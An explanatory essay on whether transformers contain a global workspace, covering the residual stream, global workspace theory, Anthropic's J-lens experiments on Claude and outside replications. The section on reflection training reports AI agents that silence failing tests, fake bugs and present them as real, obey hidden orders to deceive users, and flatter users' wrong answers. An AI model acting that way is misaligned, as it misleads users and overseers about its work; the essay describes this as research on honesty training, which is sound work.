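# Whether neural networks contain a central location where information becomes globally available

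## How information moves in a network, and what "central" could mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many simple numerical operations, using settings learned from examples. Many of these operations run in parallel, each on a different part of the problem. Researchers disagree about how a result from one part of the network becomes usable by the others. Some think a network can have a central location, or something that functions as one, where information becomes available to any process that might need it. Others think no such location exists and that "available" is shorthand for many separate local effects. The dispute began with the human brain and has spread to large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, partly because developers can read and change every number inside these models, while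 neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain.

Given the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a language model answers "8" without writing "spider", although the answer seems to depend on identifying the animal as a spider. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a representation of "spider" partway through the computation in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they replaced it with "ant", the answer changed to "6". This raises the questions of where in the network the representation is and which processes can use it. It might be available only to the process that supplies the number of legs, or equally to processes that would name the animal, translate its name into French or judge whether it is dangerous.

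### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position in the sequence. A step called the token embedding supplies the initial vector, which encodes little more than which token is at that position. The vector then passes through a fixed series of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3), each of which adds something to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores at the last position determine which token is likely to come next. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

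The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer's two blocks use it. The attention block, made up of several attention heads, brings in information from other positions. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a bank of simple units called neurons) works on one position by itself. Both take a linear projection of the stream, compute something from it and add the result back. At any depth, then, the stream equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. Elhage and colleagues call it a communication channel because it performs no computation itself. Whatever a block adds stays available to later blocks unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads serve this function.

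A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that particular directions in that space represent particular things. Some represent routine details, such as the current word's part of speech. Others represent the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, or the fact that the model is probably being tested. A direction need not line up with any single entry in the vector. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from the stream or adds to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. This makes "where is the spider?" an odd question, and the best short answer is a direction, present to some degree at certain positions and layers, in the same numbers that carry much else.

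A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and so do the neurons in the layers above. The usual explanation of how this can work is superposition, in which the network uses many more directions than it has dimensions. These directions overlap somewhat, but the overlap is tolerable because only a few of them are active at any one time. The stream is crowded, but this kind of crowding does not require the network to keep one content and drop the others.

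### Two routes

Information moves through a transformer in two ways. It passes from layer to layer at one position by staying in the residual stream, and only attention heads can move it from one position to another.

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position, using three matrices fixed in training. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and all earlier positions, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. Then it adds up the values in proportion to those weights, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In symbols, the head adds W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V x_j to position i, where x_j is the stream at position j and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. The weights A determine which positions the information comes from, and the product W_O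 W_V separately determines what the head copies and in what form. The heads in a layer operate in parallel, and each adds its own result to the stream.

The sideways route matters because, without it, a model can predict the next token only from the current one. The simplest model that Elhage and colleagues discuss has no layers, and it can learn roughly that "Obama" often follows "Barack" and little more. The spider sentence ends with "is", and without attention the vector there would contain nothing about webs or legs. Perhaps an MLP block first forms "spider" at the word "webs", and a head later carries it to "is". Or perhaps heads bring the information about webs and legs to "is", and the inference happens there. A network could do both at once, and have several copies of "spider" in different places.

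Both routes carry content only toward higher layers and later positions. The heads in layer 20 work on the vectors as they stand at layer 20, so within a forward pass they can't use a thought that first forms in layer 40 at the word "webs", even at later positions. That thought can affect them only through the output, when the model produces a token, the token joins the input, and the next pass starts again from the first layer.

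The design of the residual stream makes information globally available in a weak sense, since every later layer has access to the whole vector. But an attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, and content that the head's matrices don't pick up has no effect on it. Two contents can therefore be in the same vector at the same layer, one in a form that hundreds of components respond to and the other in a form that affects only a single neuron in a later layer. Whether language models really contain such a difference is an empirical question.

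Researchers use four basic methods to trace information in a network. Probing compares the network's internal values with a direction, or trains a simple classifier on them, to tell whether some content is present. Ablation removes a component or a direction and records what then fails. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream and records what changes. Patching replaces an internal value with one from another run, or with a chosen value, as in the replacement of "spider" with "ant". A probe can succeed even if the content it detects has no effect. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work by Gurnee and colleagues, compares such a passive record to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without influencing it. Showing that the rest of the network depends on what the probe found requires ablation, steering or patching.

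### Global workspace theory

The best-developed account of a central store comes from psychology. *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (Baars, 1988) starts from the contrast between conscious thought and mental processes that run without awareness, such as working out the grammar of a sentence. The unconscious processes are fast and accurate, and many can run at once, but each handles only its own narrow task. Conscious thought is slow and prone to error, and it handles roughly one thing at a time. People cannot think of two meanings of the word "book" at the same instant, and they can count only about four to six scattered objects at a glance. But conscious thought can deal with almost any subject and relate any two subjects to each other.

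Baars explained the contrast with an architecture in which many specialised processors share one store of small capacity, the global workspace. Processors compete or form coalitions to get a message into the workspace, which then broadcasts it to all the processors, and those that can use it respond. Baars compares this to an auditorium full of experts with one blackboard at the front. Nobody knows beforehand which expert a message will help, so it has to go where everyone can read it. Baars insists that such a system has no central executive but still needs a "central information exchange". In the original theory, then, "central" refers to a place where information is exchanged.

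The idea came partly from engineering. Hearsay, a speech-recognition program of the 1970s, could recognise almost 1,000 words. It had separate modules for different kinds of knowledge about speech, which posted their hypotheses to a shared blackboard. Its builders then found a better method for the module that handled sound, which reduced the need for cooperation between modules, so they dropped the blackboard and wrote a more specialised successor, Harpy. Baars compares this to a skill becoming automatic with practice. The comparison also leads to a testable prediction that a workspace should matter for unfamiliar problems that call for several kinds of knowledge, while routine work should bypass it.

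Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Consciousness*, turned this into a hypothesis about the brain, called the global neuronal workspace. They proposed that neurons with long-distance connections link the brain's specialised circuits for perception, movement, memory, evaluation and attention. For a content to enter the workspace, a group of neurons must represent it by firing; information stored only in the connections between neurons cannot enter. The group must also be connected to the workspace neurons in both directions. Attention then amplifies the group's firing, which excites the workspace neurons, and they excite the group in return until the activity sustains itself.

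Workspace neurons are densest in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but the hypothesis does not confine the workspace to any single place. Dehaene and Naccache say that its contours shift from moment to moment as different circuits join and drop out. They explicitly reject a "Cartesian theater", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for a single place where everything appears before an inner audience. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) describes the workspace as a distributed router that involves millions of neurons in many regions.

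The step by which content becomes globally available is called ignition. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) simulated a hierarchy of four brain areas and presented stimuli of varying length. Every stimulus, however brief, caused a pulse of activity in the two lower areas. Once the duration passed a threshold, firing spread to the two higher areas and became a lasting loop in which signals went up and down at once, while neurons that coded for competing objects fell silent. In an earlier and simpler simulation by Dehaene and Naccache, a brief burst could pass through many stages of analysis in a one-way chain of processors without setting off the loop. A transformer's forward pass looks a good deal like that one-way chain.

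Recordings from human brains fit this picture in several ways. Mashour and colleagues review experiments in which people sometimes notice a faint or masked stimulus and sometimes miss it. Brain activity can be the same in both cases for about the first 200 milliseconds. Between roughly 200 and 300 milliseconds it diverges suddenly, spreading strongly toward frontal and parietal areas when the person notices the stimulus. In one of these experiments, late activity in visual areas differed depending on whether the person had detected a sound, as expected if the brain broadcasts what it perceives. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that responses to stimuli exactly at the threshold can fall into two separate clusters, with few in between. The timing is not fully settled. When people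 see a stimulus that is irrelevant to their task, an electrical wave that peaks at around 260 milliseconds persists, but the later wave that workspace theorists had emphasised disappears. The later wave may therefore reflect what people do with a percept after they have it.

A large collaborative test of the workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory, gave mixed results. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at clearly visible faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions beforehand and took no part in the analysis. The workspace theory predicted a brief ignition in prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, because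 both events should update the workspace. Activity recorded by electrodes in prefrontal cortex distinguished faces from objects with about 70 per cent accuracy for a few tenths of a second. But prefrontal activity mostly failed to show which way a face was turned, and there was generally no ignition when the picture vanished. One of integrated information theory's main predictions also failed.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that insensitive equipment does not explain the missing response, because other areas reacted strongly when the picture vanished and the same prefrontal sites had reacted when it appeared. Defenders of the theory have published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026) describes a follow-up in monkeys and mice that no longer holds the theory to a strong prediction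 about the end of a stimulus, because an animal may not notice an event irrelevant to its task. That is reasonable, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. There is fairly good support for the idea that ignition accompanies the arrival of a perceived stimulus, but not for the idea that it accompanies every change in what a person perceives. A language model without ignition would differ from the brain as the theory describes it, but perhaps less clearly from the actual brain.

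### Availability and experience

Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness, a word that covers two things the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in 1995. Access consciousness is a system's ability to use information in reasoning, act on it and report it. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or to be in pain. In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) define global availability entirely in terms of access, as information that one can recall, act on and speak about.

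Whether access and experience can occur separately is controversial. In their 2026 commentary, Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is simply a matter of it entering the workspace. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems and contributed to the same set of commentaries, treat access and experience as distinct concepts and remain very uncertain whether language models have any experience. This disagreement doesn't affect the question of a central location, which concerns only access. Researchers can find out which processes in a network are able to use "spider" without deciding whether the network experiences anything.

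### Four meanings of "central"

People who argue about a central location often mean different things by it. At least four meanings need to be distinguished: a component, a stage of processing, a shared format and a moment in time.

A central component would be an identifiable part of the system, such as a particular attention head or brain area, that content must pass through to reach the rest. If the concept "spider" depended on one, ablating that component should leave the model unable to use the concept for any purpose, whether counting a spider's legs or naming the animal. The residual stream comes close to fitting this description because all information passes through it, but it doesn't select what to carry. The brain hypothesis posits a dedicated population of neurons, which is loosely a component, though it is spread over much of the cortex.

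A stage is a part of the processing sequence. In a transformer, a central stage would be a band of layers in which content becomes widely usable, after earlier layers have interpreted the input and before the last layers determine the output. Every position in the text passes through the same layers, so a central stage could exist at a thousand positions at once and consist of ordinary heads and neurons. Finding "spider" in the middle layers would show where it appears in the processing sequence, but wouldn't single out any particular component.

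A shared format is a common code. If many components respond to the same direction for "spider", any process that adds this direction to the stream makes the spider available to all of them, at any position and in every layer where the code holds. Dehaene and Naccache describe a common "communication protocol" between brain circuits, which sounds like a shared format. But their theory does not obviously require one code for everything, because they also say that a circuit's content becomes available to the others in its original format, without a second copy elsewhere. The workspace that Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found is mainly a format. Dehaene and colleagues note that it consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, whereas the original hypothesis about the brain involved dedicated cells.

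A moment is a point in time at which content goes from being usable by few processes to being usable by many. Ignition is the clearest proposal of this kind. It requires an abrupt change, because content that gained influence gradually would have no moment of entry. Transformers complicate this because they have two kinds of time, the sequence of layers within one forward pass and the sequence of tokens from one pass to the next. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that layer depth could play the role that time plays in the brain, but a layer does not stay active after computing its output, and the layers above it cannot send signals back.

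Any of these could be present without the others. A network might have a common code that information enters gradually, with no distinct moment when it becomes globally available. It might change state abruptly everywhere at once without any single component causing the change. An engineer could build a module that receives every message but passes it on in a form that only one other module can use. That network would have a central component but hardly any broadcast.

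## The case for a workspace inside language models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study behind the spider example, makes the fullest case so far that language models contain something like a global workspace. Its argument begins with efficiency. Several parts of a model may need the same intermediate result. If each could read only its own format, the part that produced the result would have to write it several times. With a common format, it can write the result once for any number of later parts to read. The transformer design doesn't require a common format, but training might well produce one, because it should make it easier for a model to chain steps of reasoning and apply what it knows in unfamiliar contexts.

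In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda argues that to calculate (3 + 4) × 2 in a single forward pass, a model has to carry the number 7 from one layer to the next through the residual stream. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's request. He uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why different parts of a model would represent a concept in the same format. Models retrieve facts about Jordan as soon as they process his name, before the rest of the sentence makes clear which one is needed, so "basketball" goes into the stream along with "Chicago" and many other facts. The names of many other players also lead to "basketball", and many later processes could use it, for instance to predict that a news story will mention a stadium. All of these processes therefore benefit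 from using the same direction for "basketball", much as programmers agree on an interface between the parts of a program. A concept that one circuit writes and only one other circuit reads doesn't need a shared direction and may not use one.

This is a good reason to expect a common format for the concepts a model uses most flexibly, but only a weak reason to expect a small store whose contents compete for entry, which Baars's theory also requires.

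Gurnee and colleagues call a set of representations workspace-like if it has five properties. The model can report what the representations stand for, and it can call them up or hold them on instruction. It uses them for unspoken steps of reasoning, can put the same representation to many different uses, and does much of its routine work without them. These properties all concern what the representations do, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that a language model has the full architecture the theory ascribes to the brain. They find no clearly separate processors or recurrent loops in a transformer, and they are unsure whether anything in it matches ignition. They also do not know what causes a representation to enter the workspace.

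Anthropic was also studying its own closed models. Most of the experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, whose internal values outsiders cannot access. Anthropic published its code and prompts, and it invited outside experts to comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities to the human workspace. They mention that the report was still changing in May and June 2026, partly in response to their questions, so their opinion is well informed but not independent.

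People outside Anthropic can try the method on open models. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, an online demonstration, shows "spiders" at the top of the list when a Qwen model is asked the question about the animal that spins webs. The demonstration soon covered ten more models from four families. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, and their mixed results appear below beside Anthropic's. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports a failure on a far smaller and older model.

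### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues began with the first of the five properties. If a workspace holds what a model can report, one way to find it is to look for directions that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a ranked list of words. This works fairly well near the end of the network. In earlier layers it mostly yields meaningless fragments, because the method assumes that a direction represents the same thing at every depth. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead estimates what the remaining layers do to each direction.

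Take the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and call it h_ℓ,t. A small change to this vector passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at the same position. Attention heads also carry its effects to later positions, t′. If the change is small enough, the effect is very nearly linear, which means that a matrix describes it:

change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) × change in h_ℓ,t

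The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes when one number in the middle vector changes. Its values depend on the prompt and on the two positions, so the researchers average it:

J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

The average covers all source positions t, the same and all later positions t′, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. It yields one square matrix for each layer. (In practice the researchers usually stop at the second-to-last layer, since the last one tends to add noise.) To read a particular activation h_ℓ, they calculate

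lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step, W_U is the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A single fixed matrix, J_ℓ, stands in for all the layers after ℓ. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

A toy case shows the difference, with the rescaling left out. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two words. The unembedding's row for "cat" is (1, 0) and its row for "dog" is (0, 1), so the first number in the final vector is the score for "cat" and the second is the score for "dog". At some middle layer the vector is h = (3, 1). The logit lens gives "cat" a score of 3 and "dog" a score of 1, and so it reads "cat". But suppose the later layers, on average, exchange the two numbers:

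J = [0 1; 1 0], so Jh = (1, 3)

Now "dog" scores 3 and "cat" scores 1, so the J-lens ranks "dog" first, with a weight of about 88 per cent after the softmax. A large first number in the middle layer disposes this network to output "dog", even though a large first number in the last layer would mean "cat".

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to mention a concept with whatever use the concept has in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts preserves the general readiness and weakens the effects specific to one prompt. Suppose that strengthening the "spider" direction raises the score of the word "spider" by 1 in each of four prompts. In each prompt it also raises one other word by 2: "8" in a question about legs, "araignée" in a translation into French, "no" in a question about whether the animal is an insect, and "afraid" in a story about a phobia. The other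 word ranks first on each prompt, but when the scores are averaged over all four, "spider" stays at 1 and each of the others drops to 0.5.

Averaging over later positions also matters. After "Michael Jordan", the word "basketball" is unlikely to come next but quite likely to come soon. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position only mildly outperform the logit lens on Anthropic's tests, so most of the measured improvement comes from counting later words. The number of prompts matters less, since the J-lens already outperforms competing methods with ten. Nanda's team used 25.

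A third method, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix for each layer but trains it to match the model's final output. It predicts the next word better than the J-lens at every depth, and the J-lens is the worst of the three at this. But the tuned lens tends to skip to the answer. On a question that requires identifying Mars and then its colour, it shows "red" from about 38 per cent of the way through the network, while the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". Nanda's explanation is that regression, which the tuned lens uses, predicts the model's probable final state from its current one, and so picks up everything that tends to follow. A Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal push, which is too small to trigger further reasoning, and so it stays closer to what is already there. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, and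 the J-lens found those steps more reliably on all six.

It is less obvious why a model's working concepts should line up with its output words. The paper suggests that a language model can only produce words, so a format close to its vocabulary needs the least translation. Nanda adds a guess about how training produces this alignment. Circuits that share a concept must use the same direction for it, but almost any direction would work. If the output word slightly nudges the circuits toward one direction, those nudges add up over millions of training steps while the others cancel out.

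### The J-space and the swap

Each word in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector at each layer, a direction given by the word's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. In the toy case, the vector for "dog" is (1, 0) and the vector for "cat" is (0, 1), the reverse of their unembedding rows.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space at a layer as the set of all sums of at most k J-lens vectors with no negative weights, where k is typically 25 or less. They limit the number of vectors because a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of any number of vectors could usually express any activation. Geometrically, the J-space is a large collection of cones that meet at the origin, one for each choice of k tokens. In the toy case with k = 1, it consists of two rays, one along each axis. The J-space component of h = (3, 1) is the nearest point on these rays, (3, 0), and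 the remainder is (0, 1). In Claude, the J-space component accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the residual stream.

The choice of k is somewhat arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, and so is the restriction to single tokens. "Blackmail" has no J-lens vector because the model's tokenizer splits it into pieces, so the lens shows only the fragment "black". The paper describes the J-space as an approximation to a workspace whose true directions are unknown, and Nanda agrees. The J-space also represents the workspace's contents as a loose collection, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them.

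Most of the experiments depend on one intervention, the coordinate swap, which is a form of patching. To exchange concept s for concept t, the researchers put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t]. They calculate c = V†h, the amounts of the two vectors that best fit the activation (V† is the pseudoinverse of V), and then exchange the two amounts:

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

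where σ swaps the two entries of c. Everything at right angles to both vectors stays as it was. In the toy case, c holds 3 of "dog" and 1 of "cat". After the swap h becomes (1, 3), and the J-lens reads "cat". The size of the edit depends on the difference between the two amounts. If the model hardly represents either concept along its J-lens vector, the swap does almost nothing.

### Reporting a thought and holding one

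The J-lens finds directions by their effect on words, so changing those directions should affect what the model says. The first experiments are partly a check that the method works. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category and then name it, using fourteen categories such as sports, countries and animals. For sports, "soccer" ranked high in the J-lens list just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". In the systematic version, they chose replacements at random from outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swap moved the replacement into the top five in 88 per cent of trials. Nanda's team found a weak but positive effect on Qwen.

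A second experiment is harder to explain as a vector simply forcing the model to say a word. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and they began its reply with a claim to have noticed one. Without any intervention, the model was most likely to name an elephant, and "elephant" had already appeared in the J-lens list while the model was reading the question. This suggested that the model might be retrieving its answer from its earlier J-space contents. To test this, the researchers added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the activations at the user's message. In most trials the model then named the planted concept, and it did so at the right point in the reply, not earlier. The vector had therefore made the concept available for the model to report.

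The next experiments tested whether a model can hold a thought while doing something else. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens list contained "orange" and sometimes "lemon", along with "thinking" and "imagery". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "arithmetic" appeared first, then "nine" at later layers and "seven" at still later ones. In the last few layers, the next piece of "crookedly" replaced these words. Neither fruit nor arithmetic appeared in the copied text.

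How far this amounts to control is less clear. The concept almost never appeared in the J-space when the prompt didn't mention it. But in the fruit and arithmetic tasks, merely mentioning it put it there on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. When the model was told not to think about the concept, it appeared about as often as after a bare mention, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The best evidence of control is that in every model tested, the concept appeared far less often than after a bare mention when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task. Nanda's team had moderate success with these experiments on Qwen, though he has no good explanation of how a model does it.

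Even an implicit demand can change what enters the J-space. The researchers gave the model the same passage after each of two questions. One asked for the next word, which had to be an adjective, and the other asked for the next word's part of speech. The model answered both correctly, but "adjective" appeared in the J-lens list only while it read the passage for the second question. So the model can use a grammatical category without putting its name in the J-space, and can put the name there when a question calls for it.

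### Silent steps of reasoning

If the J-space is a workspace, a model should also use it for thoughts that it has no reason to mention. The spider question is the simplest example. In another, the model was given the line "The soldier marched into the night" and completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" in the J-space made the line end in "morning light" instead. The edit changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so the model had been using the planned ending to choose the words that lead up to it.

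Another test gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt ended with a statement that the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad, and an instruction to choose again with a single letter. At the final full stop, the J-lens list contained words like "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the directions for these two sets of words reversed the choice in both cases. Nanda finds this test particularly convincing because the model doesn't need to represent a strategy at the full stop to predict the text that follows it.

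In a third test, the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". It answered with the Chinese word for "big", but the J-lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger". When the researchers swapped these for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". Nanda suspects that English and Chinese words for the same thing may have similar directions, which would weaken this evidence.

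For a more systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues wrote 50 "two-hop" questions like the spider one, each with a known unspoken step between question and answer. They swapped the unspoken concept for a random one of the same kind and counted a success only when the model's most likely answer became the one the new concept implied. The swap worked in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

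These high rates could have a simpler explanation. The direction for "spider" might overlap with the direction for "8", so that swapping in "ant" also adds some "6", and the model never takes a second step. Nanda describes a related possibility. A question about the capital of the country that makes champagne might activate a general "Frenchness" and, separately, a request for a capital. Adding the two could give "Paris" without any step in which the model identifies France. The paper tests for this by swapping either the unspoken concept or the answer itself across different ranges of layers. If swapping the concept worked only by adding the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The concept swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which is decent evidence that Claude works in two steps.

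It is not yet clear that other models do. On Qwen, swapping the concept had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. That may be right, but the outside replication still doesn't confirm what is probably the paper's most important result. The poetry experiment also failed on Qwen.

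Arithmetic allows a closer look because the order of the steps is known. The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it correctly answered as 49. In the J-lens list, 21 reached first place about 71 per cent of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers then checked these depths without using the J-lens. They took the average activation over many sums in which the first result was, say, 30, subtracted the average over sums in which it was 21, and added the difference to the stream at one layer at a time. This changed the answer only at around 71 per cent of the depth. The same method worked for the second result at around 79 per cent, and for the final answer only in the last few layers. Because two unrelated methods gave similar depths for each step, the sequence is unlikely to be an artefact of the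 J-lens. It is less certain how sharply the steps are separated, since the researchers sampled only 25 layers.

In swaps on Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Later layers performed the remaining operations on whichever number was swapped in. If the J-lens vector for 63 just pushed the model toward a certain output, both edits should have had the same result. The J-lens list also contained "doubled", as though the model had combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. Changing "doubled" to "tripled" gave 70 again, this time as 21 × 3 + 7.

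But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect. The model seems to do its first addition outside the J-space and put only the result there. Nanda's team could not reproduce the arithmetic findings on Qwen, though he thinks this could be because they made a mistake or because Qwen is a weaker model.

### One edit, several questions

The spider question can't test for broadcast because it uses the concept of a spider in only one way. So Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts asking for France's capital, language, continent and currency. They then replaced "France" with "China" in exactly the same way in each, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

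The experiment rules out a separate format for each kind of question and is good evidence for a shared one, but it provides little evidence about whether the content sits in one place. Anthropic reasons that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. This is a little too strong, because the researchers made the swap at every token position and across a band of layers, which would have changed any number of copies that used the same direction.

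The wider test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps for each question, for a total of 192 trials. At normal strength, the swap put the right new answer first in 76 trials. At double strength, which removes twice as much of the old concept and adds twice as much of the new one, it did so in 101. Success at normal strength varied widely by category. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, month swaps some of the time, animal swaps rarely, and number swaps never. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, often with the new one lower in its ranking.

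Swaps worked best when the original concept was strongly present along its J-lens vector before the intervention. The formula roughly predicts this, because exchanging two small amounts barely changes the activation. Countries had the strongest presence and number words the weakest. The paper gives two possible reasons for the weak presence of number words. The model may handle small whole numbers outside the workspace, or it may hold them in the workspace along directions that don't match their J-lens vectors. The failed swaps of 4 and 17 in the arithmetic test are consistent with both explanations. For now, the evidence for broadcast is very strong for countries and patchy for everything else.

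### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to say anything. In the last experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

Researchers took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, had Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and cut the transcript off at a random turn. They then inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a suitable answer, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the case in its own words. In one example, the model had silenced a failing software test by making a function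 do nothing, and its reflection identified this as deceptive. The researchers then deleted the principles from the transcript and trained the model to produce the reflection without them. They trained it only on the reflection, not on a better way to do the task.

In tests after the training, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had searched for software bugs, found none, and faked one by editing the code. The model had to write a short progress summary for each transcript. A second language model graded the summaries from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the fake bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. After the training, the J-lens also showed words like "honestly", "truth" and "ethical" more often at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When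 the researchers ablated the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22. The same ablation left the score at 0.25 for the model without this training.

A second test used 100 short role-plays in which the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a hidden order to deceive the user. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablating 63 directions raised it to 0.23, so part of the improvement survived the ablation. Here the ablation also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of the trained model's increase may therefore come from weakening ethical considerations that the model had before training.

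Nanda likes the technique but thinks it provides little evidence about the workspace in particular, since many theories of how language models think could have suggested it. This seems right for the fall in the scores, because training a model to write about honesty could make it more honest for many reasons. The ablation in the first test is stronger evidence, because it links nearly all of the improvement to directions that the J-lens had identified in advance as things the model might say.

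A small outside experiment suggests that the training can also make a model too ready to find fault. *Inoculate or reflect* (2026) describes an adaptation of the method to Qwen3-8B, an open model that had first been trained to praise users' answers to arithmetic problems. After the reflection training, the model agreed with wrong answers less than 2 per cent of the time, down from 52 per cent, but it disputed correct answers 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for the original model. The experiment used one model, one random seed and one artificial task, so its results may not generalise. But Anthropic's first two tests could not have revealed a model that confesses when it has done nothing wrong, because every transcript in the first contained a fake bug and every role-play in the second contained a hidden order.

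## The case against any central place

On the distributed account, local processes use whatever information they need at different depths and positions in the model. There doesn't have to be one place where many processes can access "France", as the swap experiments might suggest. Daniel Dennett developed the best-known argument for this view, which was about brains. Experiments on artificial networks later provided a different kind of support. Researchers removed, skipped and reordered parts of networks and found that the networks could still do most of what they did before.

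### Multiple drafts

Descartes believed that signals from the senses meet at the pineal gland, where the mind inspects them. Hardly anyone believes this now, but in *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that many scientists gave up Descartes's immaterial mind and kept his idea of a place in the brain where everything comes together and the order of arrival fixes the order of experience. They reject this idea because nothing in the anatomy of the brain looks like a general meeting place, and because an observer there would need perception and judgment of its own, so the theory would have to explain the same abilities again on a smaller scale.

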